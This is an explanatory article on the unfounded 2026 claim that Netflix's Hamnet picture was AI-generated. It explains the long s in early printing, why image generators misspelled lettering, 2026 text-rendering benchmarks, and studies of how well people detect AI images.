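# The Hamnet picture on Netflix and the unfounded accusation that it was made with AI

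## The Netflix picture, the accusation and the reply

On 23 August 2026, Erik Anderson posted a screenshot on the social network X of the picture Netflix was using to present the film *Hamnet* and called it "clearly AI-generated". Other people cited the lettering as proof because it looked mangled to them. Two days later, Daniel John (2026) replied in *The Hamnet Netflix controversy proves AI accusations are getting out of hand*, an article for the design website Creative Bloq, that the lettering was old, not mangled. It used the long s, a form of the lowercase s that is no longer used in ordinary printing and looks like an f to modern readers.

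This small dispute is part of a much larger argument about generative AI, software that produces new images, text, sound or video from a prompt or example material. As such software spread, viewers learned to search pictures for tells, which are visible features that people take as signs of AI, such as a malformed hand or garbled lettering. Some viewers thought they had found one in the *Hamnet* picture. John's reply largely answers whether they had good grounds for the accusation, but it barely addresses how the picture was made.

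### The film and its playbill

*Hamnet* (2025) is a historical drama directed by Chloé Zhao, who wrote the script with Maggie O'Farrell from O'Farrell's 2020 novel. Jessie Buckley plays Agnes, the wife of William Shakespeare, and Paul Mescal plays William. Their son Hamnet dies at eleven, and the film imagines that *Hamlet* came out of that grief. A written prologue explains that "Hamnet" and "Hamlet" were considered the same name in Stratford-upon-Avon. The film took about $109 million in cinemas. *Stream the Oscar-Winning Historical Drama Hamnet on Netflix Now* (Mallikarjuna, 2026), published on Netflix's own site, notes that it had eight Oscar nominations. Buckley won Best Actress.

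Netflix licensed *Hamnet* rather than making it. Focus Features, which belongs to Universal, released the film in American cinemas in November 2025. NBCUniversal, Universal's parent, announced it for its own streaming service, Peacock, from 6 March 2026, and Netflix's American service had it from 6 July. Moore (2026) explains in *Paul Mescal and Jessie Buckley's Heartbreaking Oscar-Winning Period Drama* that under Universal's licensing deal, the film spends four months on Peacock, ten on Netflix and a final four on Peacock. The publicity pictures for a licensed film may come from the distributor or from the streaming service, so it is certain only that Netflix displayed the disputed picture.

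The disputed picture shows a flyer for *Hamlet*, and a similar flyer features in the story. Late in the film, Agnes's stepmother, Joan, visits her. According to Scraps from the Loft's *Hamnet (2025)*, an unofficial transcript, Joan offers condolences on the death of William's father and asks after William. Agnes says he is busy with a comedy, but Joan tells her that the new play is a tragedy and the whole town is talking about it. Joan shows her a playbill, a printed sheet advertising a performance, and reminds her that she had warned her against the marriage. Agnes sends her away but keeps thinking about how William has not spoken to the family for months and has told them nothing about the play.

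She travels to London with her brother Bartholomew, finds William's lodgings empty and goes to the theatre. There she hears the actors use her son's name and shouts at them to stop. As the performance goes on, she comes to understand that the play is a tribute to the boy.

The sheet of paper sets off the last part of the film. According to Scraps from the Loft, nobody in the scene reads it aloud, so the audience has to read it for themselves. A film-maker who cares about period would have good reason to get the lettering right, and Zhao seems to have cared. Focus Features' *All the World's a Stage for Hamnet's Décor*, an interview with the production designer Fiona Crombie from before the dispute, introduces her as the person Zhao brought in to help recreate the lived reality of Shakespeare's world. This doesn't prove that the flyer in the Netflix picture is the prop from the film, but it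 does mean that old-fashioned lettering on a *Hamlet* flyer is what one would expect.

### The post

Anderson's screenshot showed the film's splash page, the large picture that a streaming service puts on a film's own page. The post drew hundreds of thousands of views. That number measures how far the accusation spread, but it is little evidence of how many people believed it, because X counts a view whatever the reader thinks of the post.

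Complaints about the post focused on the text on the flyer. Readers saw letters that seemed wrong, such as an f where the word needed an s, and took them for the kind of errors that image generators had become known for making in signs, labels and book covers.

The mistake was understandable, even if it is easy to be unkind about it once the answer is known. Most fluent readers of English have seldom had to read a long s, and someone glancing at a film's page on a streaming service is not thinking about old printing. The accusers were also relying on a rule that had worked elsewhere, that garbled lettering is a sign of an AI-made picture.

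They also had some reason to be suspicious of Netflix. Creative Bloq's *Netflix gets roasted over dodgy AI art (again)* (2025) recounts earlier criticism of the company for what appeared to be AI-upscaled images in a true crime documentary, the use of AI to expand artwork for the second season of the animated series *Arcane*, and an apparently AI-generated thumbnail for a Korean cookery show. Netflix withdrew the *Arcane* poster.

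The post overstates its case with the word "clearly". An odd-looking picture with odd-looking text is a fair reason to ask whether somebody used AI. The lettering would have been strong enough evidence to settle the question only if it had no ordinary explanation, but the subject of the film provided one.

### John's reply

John begins by conceding that the picture looks over-sharp and "a little Photoshopped". This is sensible, since he accepts that Anderson was reacting to something that is really there. He also raises another possible explanation, since heavy retouching can make a photograph look hard and artificial without any image generator.

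The rival explanation, that the picture was Photoshopped, no longer rules out AI, because Adobe added generative tools to Photoshop in 2023. An over-sharp look can come from ordinary retouching or from AI, so it does little to show which was used.

John then turns from the look of the picture to its text, which was the subject of the complaint. He is definite that the supposed errors are correct old spelling, with the long s where a printer of the past would have put it. If that is right, the accusation loses its main evidence. The accusers had said, in effect, that no competent person would have set those letters, but a competent person might well have done so for a flyer in a film about Shakespeare.

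The explanation of the long s fully answers those who cited only the lettering. Anderson may also have been going by the picture's general look, the same over-sharpness that John noticed, which the explanation doesn't address. That leaves some case for the accusation, but a much weaker one than "clearly AI-generated" requires.

John then argues more broadly that people have begun to reject what they do not recognise. The line under his headline reads, "Just because you don't recognise something, doesn't mean it's AI." That is plainly true as a rule of reasoning, but it is more doubtful as a diagnosis of what went wrong here. The accusers were not objecting to everything unfamiliar. They saw wrong letters inside otherwise plausible words and took them as a sign of AI because AI pictures had often shown the same flaw. Someone quite open to strange old things could make that mistake. One flyer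 is also not enough to show that accusations of AI use have got out of hand in general, as the headline claims.

John concedes that some accusations of AI use turn out to be right. Creative Bloq, which also ran his article, published an example two hours later that morning. *The Masters of the Universe AI art controversy* (Foley, 2026) discusses AI art in film-making under the line "Artists' worst fears have been confirmed."

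### Who else has spoken

The dispute seems to have drawn little attention. Searches of the web and news sites found no other coverage, no correction by Anderson, and no statement from Netflix, the studio or the people who made the film's props. Such searches do not reliably cover replies to X posts or forum threads, so a retraction or a comment from someone who worked on the picture could exist there.

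That leaves Creative Bloq as the main source for the whole affair, and John reports the accusation there in order to rebut it. His account of the lettering is no less reliable for that, since anyone who knows old printing can check it against the picture. There is more reason for care about how large the controversy was. His article is about accusations getting out of hand, and a post's large view count can make it look as if this one did, whether the people who saw it were outraged or just scrolling past.

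The companies' silence is hard to interpret as evidence for or against the accusation. Netflix may have thought a complaint about one picture not worth answering, preferred not to discuss how it produces its artwork, or been showing a file that came from the distributor.

### Unfounded and false

An accusation is unfounded if no good evidence supports it, and false if it is wrong about how the work was made. People use the two words interchangeably, but in this case the difference determines what anyone can justifiably say.

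Suppose a guest says that a cake came from a packet and points to its black specks as evidence. The baker explains that the specks are cardamom. They were never a good reason for the guest's claim, but the cake may still have come from a packet.

John showed that the letters on the flyer have an innocent explanation, the long s, which removes the evidence that the accusers relied on. People are left with whatever view of the *Hamnet* picture they would have held if they had never looked at the flyer. His explanation does not prove that a person made the picture without AI. That would take other evidence, such as a statement from the designer or a record of how the file was edited, and neither has come to light.

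Correct period lettering may count slightly in favour of a human maker, because it suggests that somebody who knew how old printing looked worked on the flyer. But the flyer is only one part of the picture, and "AI-generated" can describe several ways of working. A designer could photograph a real prop with period lettering, then use software to extend the background to fill a wide screen, which is roughly what critics said had happened with the *Arcane* artwork. Software could have enlarged and sharpened a genuine still, which would also explain the over-sharp finish. Or somebody could have asked an image generator for an old playbill and got the right letters. In each of these cases, the long s would be correct even though AI had been used. A photograph retouched by hand would fit what is visible equally well.

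The evidence therefore supports calling the accusation "unfounded", at least as people argued it from the lettering. Nobody has yet produced the evidence about how the picture was made that would be needed to call it "false".

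## The long s, the letter that was taken for an error

John's defence of the flyer rests on the long s, a letter that English printers used for more than three hundred years and then abandoned within about twenty years. Thousands of their books survive, so anyone can compare the flyer's use of the letter with theirs.

### Shape and history

Before about 1800, printers had two forms of the small s, the round s of today and the long s (ſ), which stood for the same sound. *Long s* (2008), an essay on the type history blog Typefoundry, describes the long s as an f without the right-hand part of its crossbar. In upright type, the main difference is that the bar of an f passes through the stem, while a ſ has only a small nub on the left. In italic type the nub usually disappears too, and Harvard University's *Aphorisms on Early Printed Books* compares the result to a stretched round s.

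The long s began in Roman handwriting, where quick writers drew the s as a tall, straggling stroke. By the fourth century it had the shape that medieval scribes later copied into their books. The round s resembles the capital S of Roman inscriptions. Ninth-century scribes mostly used only the long s, but from the twelfth century scribes used it at the beginning and in the middle of words and the round s at the end. The first printers modelled their type on the handwriting of their time and kept this practice.

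The letter went out of use quickly. Typefoundry gives much of the credit to the Paris printer François-Ambroise Didot, who left it out of the new type he began to commission in about 1781. The London printer John Bell followed him, and explained in the introduction to his 1788 edition of Shakespeare that he wanted to make lines look more open and stop readers confusing the long s with f. The mix-up over the *Hamnet* flyer was therefore a known nuisance more than two centuries ago.

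Andrew West measured the decline of the long s for his blog, BabelStone (2006), by searching Google's scanned books for "those" and "thoſe". For 1790 he found 7 matches with the round s and 191 with the long one. The round s first outnumbered the long s in 1801, and by 1810 the count was 492 to 66. *The Times* switched to the round s from one day's issue to the next in September 1803, without telling its readers.

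A few printers revived the long s in the mid-nineteenth century because it looked antique, so people have been using it to make new printing look old for well over 150 years. A flyer for a film set in Shakespeare's time would be another example.

### Where printers put it

Printers followed the scribes' basic rule, using a long s at the start or in the middle of a word and a round s at the end. They set "success" as "ſucceſs".

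There were exceptions. Language Hat's *The Rules for Long S* reproduces West's list for English books of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Printers used a round s before an apostrophe, as in "clos'd", and next to an f, as in "ſatisfaction" and "offset". Before b and k, as in "husband" and "ask", they used a round s until about 1750 and usually a long one after that. West had to work much of this out from the books because the grammars and dictionaries of the period gave only vague advice. He warns that books from the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, which include the first editions of *Hamlet*, may differ in some details.

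According to Typefoundry, very few texts printed from type between the fifteenth century and the late eighteenth depart from the basic rule. People writing by hand followed it much less strictly, and some hardly used the long s at all.

The top of a long s hung over the next letter and could collide with it if that letter was tall, so type-makers began casting common pairs, including ſt, as single pieces of metal.

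### Reading the flyer

John gives the disputed words as "firft appearance on stage". The correct spelling has two s's, one in the middle of "first" and one at the start of "stage", each followed by a t. None of the exceptions applies, so a printer following the usual rule would have set "firſt appearance on ſtage". A printer who had the joined ſt could have used it in both words.

John's version differs from that in two ways. The first, his f, may mean nothing, because ordinary keyboards have no key for ſ and people who want to show one often type an f. Finding out which letter is on the flyer would require enlarging the picture and looking at the right-hand side of the stem. If there is no bar there, the letter is a long s and the accusers misread it. If the bar goes all the way across, the letter is an f and the flyer does contain an error, but one that a human designer could easily make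 by half remembering what old printing looks like or using a font with no ſ. Even an enlargement might not be conclusive, because the right half of the bar could be only a few pixels wide and heavy sharpening can distort strokes that small.

The round s in "stage" is harder to explain. John may have typed the word in the modern way because his readers only needed to see the disputed letter. But if he copied the flyer exactly, it follows the old rule in one word but not the other, and his claim that the spelling is correct is only half right.

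An inconsistency like that would suggest a modern imitation, but not whether a person or an image generator made it. A designer might know that old books have an f-like s in the middle of words but not realise that it also belongs at the start. Or the designer might know the rule and ignore it to keep "stage" readable, which would be sensible because film audiences see the sheet for only a few seconds. An image generator could also produce a half-correct phrase. Correct period lettering is slight evidence of a human maker, and the inconsistency would weaken that evidence.

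If the flyer imitates handwriting rather than print, even this doesn't hold, since writers mixed the two forms freely.

### The *Hamlet* title pages

The best printed comparisons are the early quartos of *Hamlet*, small books made from sheets folded twice. The first came out in 1603. According to the transcriber's note in Project Gutenberg's *The Tragicall Historie of Hamlet, Prince of Denmarke*, volunteers converted the long s to the modern letter, so the original used it.

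The second quarto, of 1604, is a closer test. The 1923 reprint of Shakespeare's *The Tragicall Historie of Hamlet Prince of Denmarke* reproduces its title page with the old letters. The play is a "Tragicall Hiſtorie" by "William Shakeſpeare", enlarged to "almoſt as much againe as it was", and is "to be ſold at his ſhoppe" in "Fleetſtreet". The s is long at the start of "ſold" and "ſhoppe" and round at the end of "was" and "his". The pair st, the one that matters on the flyer, occurs in four words on the page, always with a long s.

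A viewer who had seen that page would have found nothing strange in "firſt". The same viewer might well have wondered about "stage".

### The playbills nobody can check

Title pages are different from playbills, however, and no playbill from Shakespeare's lifetime is known to exist. In *Review of Stern, Tiffany. Documents of Performance in Early Modern England*, Egan (2011) dates the earliest surviving playbill to 1687, some seventy years after Shakespeare died.

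The theatre historian Tiffany Stern suggests, in the book that Egan reviews, that surviving title pages show roughly what the lost playbills looked like. Stern points out that both came from printers' shops and went up around London as advertisements, and that people could mistake one for the other. A Columbia University page on the early book trade gives some support to the idea that title pages served as posters, since it also describes publishers printing extra copies to hang in bookshops and around the city. Egan is not convinced that they show what playbills looked like. Stern's evidence that people confused the two dates from 1673, and Egan considers the whole argument a string of guesses.

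The V&A's *Theatre posters*, a history on the London museum's website, describes the earliest playbills as slips of about 17.5 by 7.5 centimetres, most of them handwritten. Some were being printed by 1587, when a printer obtained a licence to produce bills for players. The oldest playbill the page shows, though, is from 1701.

Whoever designed the flyer therefore had no original to copy, and could reasonably have modelled it on a title page or a handwritten slip. This makes it hard to call any version of the flyer either authentic or wrong for its period. It is only possible to say that a London printer of about 1600 would have used a long s in "first".

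### Would a playbill have said that?

The wording looks more modern than the long s. People of the time who advertised or registered a play tended to write that a company had "acted" it. The title page of 1603, as transcribed in Shakespeare's *Hamlet (Quarto 1, 1603)* from Internet Shakespeare Editions, has "As it hath beene diuerse times acted", and the publishers' register for 1602 has "latelie Acted". The word was still used this way in 1697, on the earliest known playbill with a connection to Shakespeare. That playbill, catalogued in Folger Shakespeare Library's *At the new theatre in Little Lincolns-Inn Fields*, advertises John Dryden's version of *Troilus and Cressida* as "Not acted these 16 years" and promises that the play "will be reviv'd".

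"First appearance", by contrast, sounds like an actor's debut rather than a play's, and according to the V&A, actors' names began to appear on bills only around the end of the seventeenth century. The missing "the" in "on stage" also seems modern; the bill of 1697 forbids anyone to stand "on the stage". But three documents are a small sample, and the early playbills are lost, so nobody can rule the phrase out.

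A company with a new tragedy had good reason to advertise that it was new, though it would probably have chosen other words. Tiffany Stern's *Playbills and title-pages* (2009) explains that London theatres normally put on a different play every day, so people needed a way to find out what was on. Egan mentions a visitor, Samuel Kiechel, who reported in 1585 that audiences paid double for a first performance.

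A film prop has to look old but make sense immediately to people who have never seen a playbill, so one would expect it to combine modern wording with old letterforms. An image generator might well produce the same mixture, so the wording does not help to decide between the two explanations.

### Machines misread it too

The accusers mistook the long s (ſ) for an f, and optical character recognition, the software that turns pictures of pages into searchable text, has made the same mistake on an enormous scale. West's research for BabelStone depended on this error. Google's software usually read ſ as f, so West could find old printings of "huſband" by searching for "hufband". By 2013 Google had corrected most of these errors, and the trick no longer worked in its tool for charting how often words occur.

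Other scans still have these errors. In the machine-read text of a 1611 edition of Shakespeare's *The Tragedy of Hamlet Prince of Denmarke*, a sentry calls out "Nay anfwer me". Later Hamlet tells his soul to sit still because foul deeds will rise, and the software produces "fit ftill my foule, foule deedes will rife", turning "soul" and "foul" into the same word. A spelling checker would miss some misreadings, because "fit" is also a word.

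The software had even more trouble with ſt, the pair on the flyer. It sometimes read the pair as a single d, so "must" became "mud", and "dust" became "dud" in the line where Hamlet's mother tells him not to seek his noble father in the dust. Yet the same text has "skirts" and "asking" with a normal s, probably because printers in 1611 generally used a round s before k.

Because of errors like these, even an f on the flyer in place of a true ſ would be poor evidence that a machine had made it. Much old English text has reached the internet through scans like this one, with f where the page had ſ. A designer who looked up old spelling online could have copied "firft" from such a text in good faith, and a generative model trained on the same material could also have picked it up there.

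## Why garbled lettering became a sign of AI, and whether it still is

The people who claimed the *Hamnet* picture was made with AI were treating garbled lettering as a sign of AI, which had worked well for years. Early image generators could produce a convincing shopfront with nonsense on its sign. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* traces this weakness back to January 2021, when OpenAI's generator DALL-E first drew wide attention. By August 2026 the best generators spelled almost everything correctly, so garbled lettering had become a much weaker sign of AI, though it still had some value.

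### From a prompt to a picture

Most early generators were diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to a huge number of captioned pictures, and the program learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image is left.

The prompt steers this process. A component called the text encoder turns its words into lists of numbers, and the program uses those numbers at every step. If the prompt is for an old playbill that reads "first appearance", the noise gradually turns into paper, ink and rows of letters.

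The trouble starts with the encoder, which in most of these generators never receives the letters. Other software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. A common word like "first" is usually a single token, so the encoder gets one number for it. That number doesn't show that the word has five letters or that the fourth is an s.

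The drawing stage also causes problems. A diffusion model refines the whole picture at once rather than writing letter by letter. *UltraText Bench* (2026), a test of how well generators draw large amounts of text, points out that a near miss is good enough in most of a picture. A leaf with a slightly wrong edge still looks like a leaf, but one misplaced stroke can turn a letter into a different one, as with ſ and f, or into no letter at all. Many generators also work on a compressed version of the picture, which can lose fine strokes.

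Training did little to correct this. The usual training score averages errors over the whole picture, so a wrong letter on a small sign barely affects it. Pictures whose captions spell out the lettering are also rarer than ordinary captioned pictures. *UltraText Bench* offers its explanations as plausible causes and did not test them, but the evidence about the encoder is better.

### The experiments of 2022

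Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, tested whether image generators spelled badly because their encoders had no access to individual letters. The researchers, most of them at Google, first tested the encoders alone by having them spell single words. The largest version of T5, an encoder used in Google's generator Imagen, spelled only 66% of the most common English words correctly. ByT5, a related model that receives ordinary English text one letter at a time, spelled 98% correctly.

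Extra training helped T5, which then spelled 90% of rare words correctly but only 68% of the most common ones. A rare word breaks into several pieces that also turn up in other words, so the model can learn from those words how each piece is spelled. For T5, 87% of the most common words were a single piece, and practice on other words does not help the model spell them.

The one exception was PaLM, a Google language model more than a hundred times the size of the T5 encoder. It also received tokens instead of letters, yet it spelled at least 99% of English words correctly after seeing only 20 examples. Liu and colleagues called this the "spelling miracle" and suspected that very large models pick up spelling from things like pronunciation guides, alphabetical lists and typing errors.

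The team then trained five image generators on the same pictures, for the same number of steps, with different encoders. Each generator drew four signs for each of 500 words, and optical character recognition software read the results. The generators whose encoders had access to individual letters beat the others by at least 25 percentage points on the most common words and 30 on the rarest. The best results were 94% on common words and 83% on rare ones. The true lead may be larger, because the software marked some correct signs as misspelled, and did so more often for the generators that spelled better.

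Even the best generators with access to individual letters sometimes dropped, repeated or merged them, and all struggled with longer text. The researchers attributed those faults to the part of the program that draws the image.

### How generators learned to spell

In these experiments, the generators that relied on ByT5 alone followed the rest of the prompt less closely, so the team combined a small ByT5 with the ordinary T5 encoder. This kept most of the gain in spelling and made the encoder less than 5% larger. Other researchers addressed garbled lettering by giving the generator a ready-made image of the letters to follow, or by having a language model plan where each piece of text should go.

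The training data improved too. In a sample of 100 pictures from the collection that Liu and colleagues used, about 71 contained text, and in about 60% the caption matched some of the lettering. Later teams built collections specifically for long and structured text. Some also ran character recognition on the output during training and rewarded the generator for legible, correct words.

The largest change was building image generators on large language models. According to the news site Villpress, the chatbot ChatGPT used to make pictures by calling on DALL-E, a separate diffusion model, whereas GPT Image 2, which OpenAI released in April 2026, produces text and images in one system. In *A New Top Banana*, an article on Duke University's website, Toback (2026) describes GPT Image 2's method as "reasoning before rendering".

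PaLM's results suggest that this would help because a large enough language model has already learned to spell, whether or not it receives single letters, and an image generator built on one can use that knowledge. None of these accounts includes a test of that explanation, but it fits the timing of the improvement.

### What the scores measure

Results for lettering vary widely with how researchers measure it. One widely used test, CVTG-2K, has 2,000 English prompts, each with two to five separate pieces of text, and measures the share of requested words that appear correctly in the picture. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey from April, puts the leading results between 0.83 and 0.87 and notes that every system did worse as the number of pieces grew. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), which introduces a generator released in September, reports 0.875, which means about one word in eight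 is still wrong or missing.

*UltraText Bench*, from October 2026, is harder. Its 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, ask for pictures such as shop signs, posters, menus and invoices, each with 4 to 12 pieces of text. An AI model that can read images compares the result with the requested text and scores it out of 100, mostly on whether the wording is correct, complete and legible. The overall figures below are averages across both languages.

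| Generator | Overall | English, about 490 characters | English, about 2,390 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 99.35 | 99.73 | 99.36 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 97.00 | 98.82 | 96.82 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 (Alibaba) | 67.96 | 86.50 | 42.86 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 57.96 | 97.28 | 77.21 |
| GPT Image 1 | 37.91 | 75.81 | 37.92 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.48 | 18.48 | 9.14 |

The phrase John gives from the flyer, "first appearance on stage", has 25 characters, while the shortest English prompt in this test has 278. A leading image generator of mid-2026 should therefore have been able to render the phrase easily.

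However, these scores are not percentages of correct letters. *UltraText Bench* includes a picture of computer code that got full marks although some of its small characters were visibly degraded. AI models that read images can also read a misspelled word as if it were spelled correctly, as a person in a hurry does.

*WeGenBench* (June 2026) reports less favorable results for the same two leaders. It measures recall, the share of the requested characters that appear in the picture, and precision, the share of the characters in the picture that were requested. Nano Banana 2 had a recall of 0.82 but a precision of 0.43, and GPT Image 2 had 0.85 and 0.52. *WeGenBench* attributes Nano Banana 2's low precision to invented text and typographical noise. But precision also falls when a generator adds correctly spelled words that nobody requested, so a low score does not necessarily mean that half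 the lettering was garbled.

Informal tests disagree as well. In December, Meow Apps (2026), which makes add-ons for websites, gave nine generators one attempt each at a full recipe card. Eight printed every word correctly, and the company declared text "solved". Triple Whale, a marketing software company, reached the same verdict after ten clean advertisements but withdrew it in *Sixty Ads, Five Models*. When it made sixty, the text went wrong in eight, with results such as "HARY'S" for the brand Harry's. At that rate, ten ads in a row would still come out clean about a quarter of the time, so small tests like these can easily miss the problem.

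### Where lettering still goes wrong

Small and crowded text is the main remaining weakness of image generators. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which introduces a family of generators, recommends a separate version for text over about 100 characters or words. A flyer that fills only part of a wide picture is risky even if it has few letters, because they may be tiny.

Generators can also garble text that the prompt doesn't specify. The prompts in *UltraText Bench* contain every word that should appear, so a high score shows that a generator can copy words, but not that it can letter the books on the shelf when someone asks only for a writer's study. *More on GPT-5 pseudo-text in graphics*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes book spines that came out as "Jonis Joyce" and "Tohi Morrison". A prompt for a woman holding an old playbill could go wrong in the same way if it didn't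 give the playbill's wording.

Older generators are also still in use. The only one to fail the Meow Apps test was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from August 2025, whose images included the text "8 tbp vegetable oil" and an engine part labelled "Camchaft".

Nobody has established when the disputed *Hamnet* picture was made. If it dates from the film's American release in November 2025, most available generators were weaker at lettering, and bad lettering was a more reasonable ground for suspicion. By the summer of 2026, when the film came to Netflix, a designer could have used GPT Image 2, and a misspelled four-word phrase would have been a surprising result.

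### Different kinds of wrong letters

People use "garbled" for several different faults, and some are much better evidence of AI than others.

The most telling errors are invented letters, which look like writing from a distance but belong to no alphabet. Futurism, a technology news site, found "incoherent scribbling" on AI-made posters for tattoo parlours in New York. A person using a font can hardly make this mistake by accident, because every character in the font is real. Good image generators now rarely make it either, so a viewer who relies on this sign will miss most AI pictures. Invented letters in large, clear type still point strongly to AI, but they are weaker evidence in tiny type, where heavy sharpening or compression can also garble real letters.

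Misspellings use real letters in the wrong places. Liu and colleagues found that generators without access to letters produced "accomidate", which sounds like the right word, and turned irregular verbs into regular ones, such as "fighted" for "fought". People make both mistakes, so a single misspelling is weak evidence of AI. "Tohi Morrison" is stronger evidence, because a person who knows the name is unlikely to misspell it that way.

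The long s is an example of a consistent substitution, in which one letter replaces another wherever a rule calls for it. Generators can also make consistent errors. Those with the T5 encoder got at least 10% of common words wrong in all four attempts. But those failures were on particular words, so they would not explain an s that changes shape with its place in the word. A spelling convention easily explains this pattern, which makes it poor evidence of AI. The pattern suggests that whoever or whatever produced the text was following the habits of old printers.

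The flyer has very little text to check for such a pattern. In the phrase John gives, the disputed letter appears only in "first", and one word is not enough to show consistency. Any other legible words on the sheet would help.

The old joined ſt could have made the misreading more likely. Liu and colleagues saw merged letters, among other faults, in every kind of generator they trained. Someone who had learned to look for merged letters, and had never seen a joined ſt, would have seen two apparent errors in one word.

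### Could a generator have set the long s?

Garbled lettering is probably still a sign of AI, although nobody seems to have published a test using old typefaces. *UltraText Bench* covers newspapers, posters and certificates but has no category for them. Automatic scoring would be awkward because character recognition software often reads the long s (ſ) as f, and would mark a correct one as a mistake.

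Computers store ſ as its own character, so a designer could paste "firſt appearance on ſtage" into the prompt and ask for that exact text. The generator would then only have to copy it. GPT Image 2 scored 98.61 on the hardest Chinese prompts in *UltraText Bench*, and many Chinese characters are far more intricate than ſ. If it got the letter wrong, it would probably draw an ordinary s or an f, which are much more common in the pictures it learned from.

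Asking for a playbill of 1600 without supplying the spelling is a harder test, because the generator has to apply the printers' rule itself. A system built on a large language model was probably trained on plenty of writing about the long s, and a reasoning step may let it work out the spelling before it draws. Even if the system applied the rule unevenly, a designer could run the prompt several times and keep the best result.

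Related work gives only indirect support. *Exploring text-to-image generation for historical document image retrieval* (2025) used AI-made pictures of old documents to search a collection for similar pages. The searches worked reasonably well, but two pages can have similar layouts even if the letters on one are wrong. In May 2024, the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *The Spectre of AI-Generated Historical Documents* still treated fully realistic documents with authentic-looking text as yet to come. Generators have improved a great deal since then.

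The generator may not have drawn the letters. In the exchange on Language Log, the chatbot suggested leaving the book spines blank and adding the names afterwards in real type. A designer could have done the same with the flyer, using a font based on old type to add perfect period lettering to an otherwise AI-made picture.

Correct lettering is now only weak evidence of human work. It was better evidence in 2022, when few image generators could reliably spell even a modern word on a sign.

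### The poster for *Artificial*

People can also produce the signs of AI on purpose. On 19 November 2026, almost three months after the *Hamnet* dispute, the distributor Neon released a poster for *Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's film about the dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It shows Andrew Garfield, as Altman, standing in a wood with San Francisco behind him. Human artists made the poster and filled it with deliberate AI-style mistakes, including an upside-down aeroplane and a half-sunken Golden Gate Bridge, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Biopic 'Artificial' Unveils Bizarre New Poster With Hidden AI Errors* (2026).

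ReasonWhy's *La película "Artificial" juega con la cultura de la IA* (2026) names the makers of the *Artificial* poster as the illustrator Mike Thompson and the studio Gravillis. The poster has a line of tiny vertical type in the lower right corner to the effect that humans created it, and Neon published a video of how they did it. A viewer who judged the poster by counting its errors would have been confident that AI made it, and would have been wrong. The video is much better evidence of how the poster was made than anything in the picture itself.

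The artists seem to have left the lettering alone. Sopitas' *Genios*, an article on a Mexican culture site, mentions shapes that imitate letters as a familiar sign of AI, but the planted errors it lists are all in the scenery, including a face in a tree, branches that turn into snakes and a road that runs into a hillside. A film poster has to tell people the title, which is a practical reason not to garble it.

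Sopitas also finds meanings in the mistakes. It reads the face as Pinocchio, for the lies people have told about AI, and the flooded bridge as a comment on global warming or the water AI consumes. Those readings are guesses, but it is useful to check whether an odd detail suits the picture's subject. If it does, as the lettering on the *Hamlet* flyer does, it may well be deliberate.

People can mistake human work for AI work even when the artist isn't deliberately imitating AI. Creative Bloq's *How a Devil Wears Prada 2 artist nailed AI slop* describes a meme in the film that viewers took for slop, the common insult for careless AI-made material. A human artist had made it and arrived at the look by accident.

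## How well people tell AI images from human-made ones

The people who accused Netflix were judging the *Hamnet* picture by eye. Studies have found that people usually tell AI images from human-made ones better than they would by guessing, but often not by much. In most of the larger tests, ordinary viewers mistook between a quarter and two fifths of human-made pictures for AI. These false alarms are the errors that matter most for an accusation, and a single figure for overall accuracy can hide how common they are.

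### Skill and suspicion

A viewer's hit rate is the share of AI-made pictures they call AI, and their false-alarm rate is the share of human-made pictures they call AI. Someone who calls every picture AI scores 100% on both but shows no skill at telling the two kinds apart.

Psychologists separate skill from suspicion with a method called signal detection theory. Suppose that every picture strikes a viewer as more or less AI-like. AI-made pictures tend to land higher on that scale than human-made ones, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves side by side. The viewer says "AI" whenever a picture passes a certain point, the threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves:

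d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d' of 0 means the viewer cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart. The measure of the threshold, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is 0 for a viewer who favours neither answer and negative for one who leans towards saying "AI".

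A hypothetical viewer catches 70% of AI pictures and wrongly flags 40% of human-made ones. The z values are 0.52 and −0.25, so d' is about 0.8. A year later, after reading a lot about AI fakes, the same viewer catches 84% but wrongly flags 58%. The z values are now 0.99 and 0.20, and d' is still about 0.8. The viewer is no better at telling the two kinds of picture apart but has become more suspicious, which moves c from −0.14 to −0.60.

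The viewer now catches 14 more of every 100 AI images, and may well feel sharper for it, but also wrongly flags 18 more of every 100 human-made pictures as AI. Accuracy on an even mix of the two therefore falls from 65% to 63%.

### What the experiments found

In the autumn of 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 artworks, 24 by people and 26 by AI, and asked readers which were which. The human works ran from fifteenth-century panel paintings to digital illustration. The blog's author had left out AI pictures with garbled text or malformed hands, so readers could not rely on the best-known signs of AI. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people, who got 60.6% right on average.

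Faces were much easier to judge. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 1,667 adults aged 20 to 69, first reported in the same team's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026). Each person practised on four portraits with feedback, then judged 20 more. Half were real photographs and half were AI versions of such photographs, made with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. People were right 85% of the time. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. The older people were worse at telling real from AI portraits (their d' was lower) but no more inclined to call a portrait AI, as their threshold stayed near neutral.

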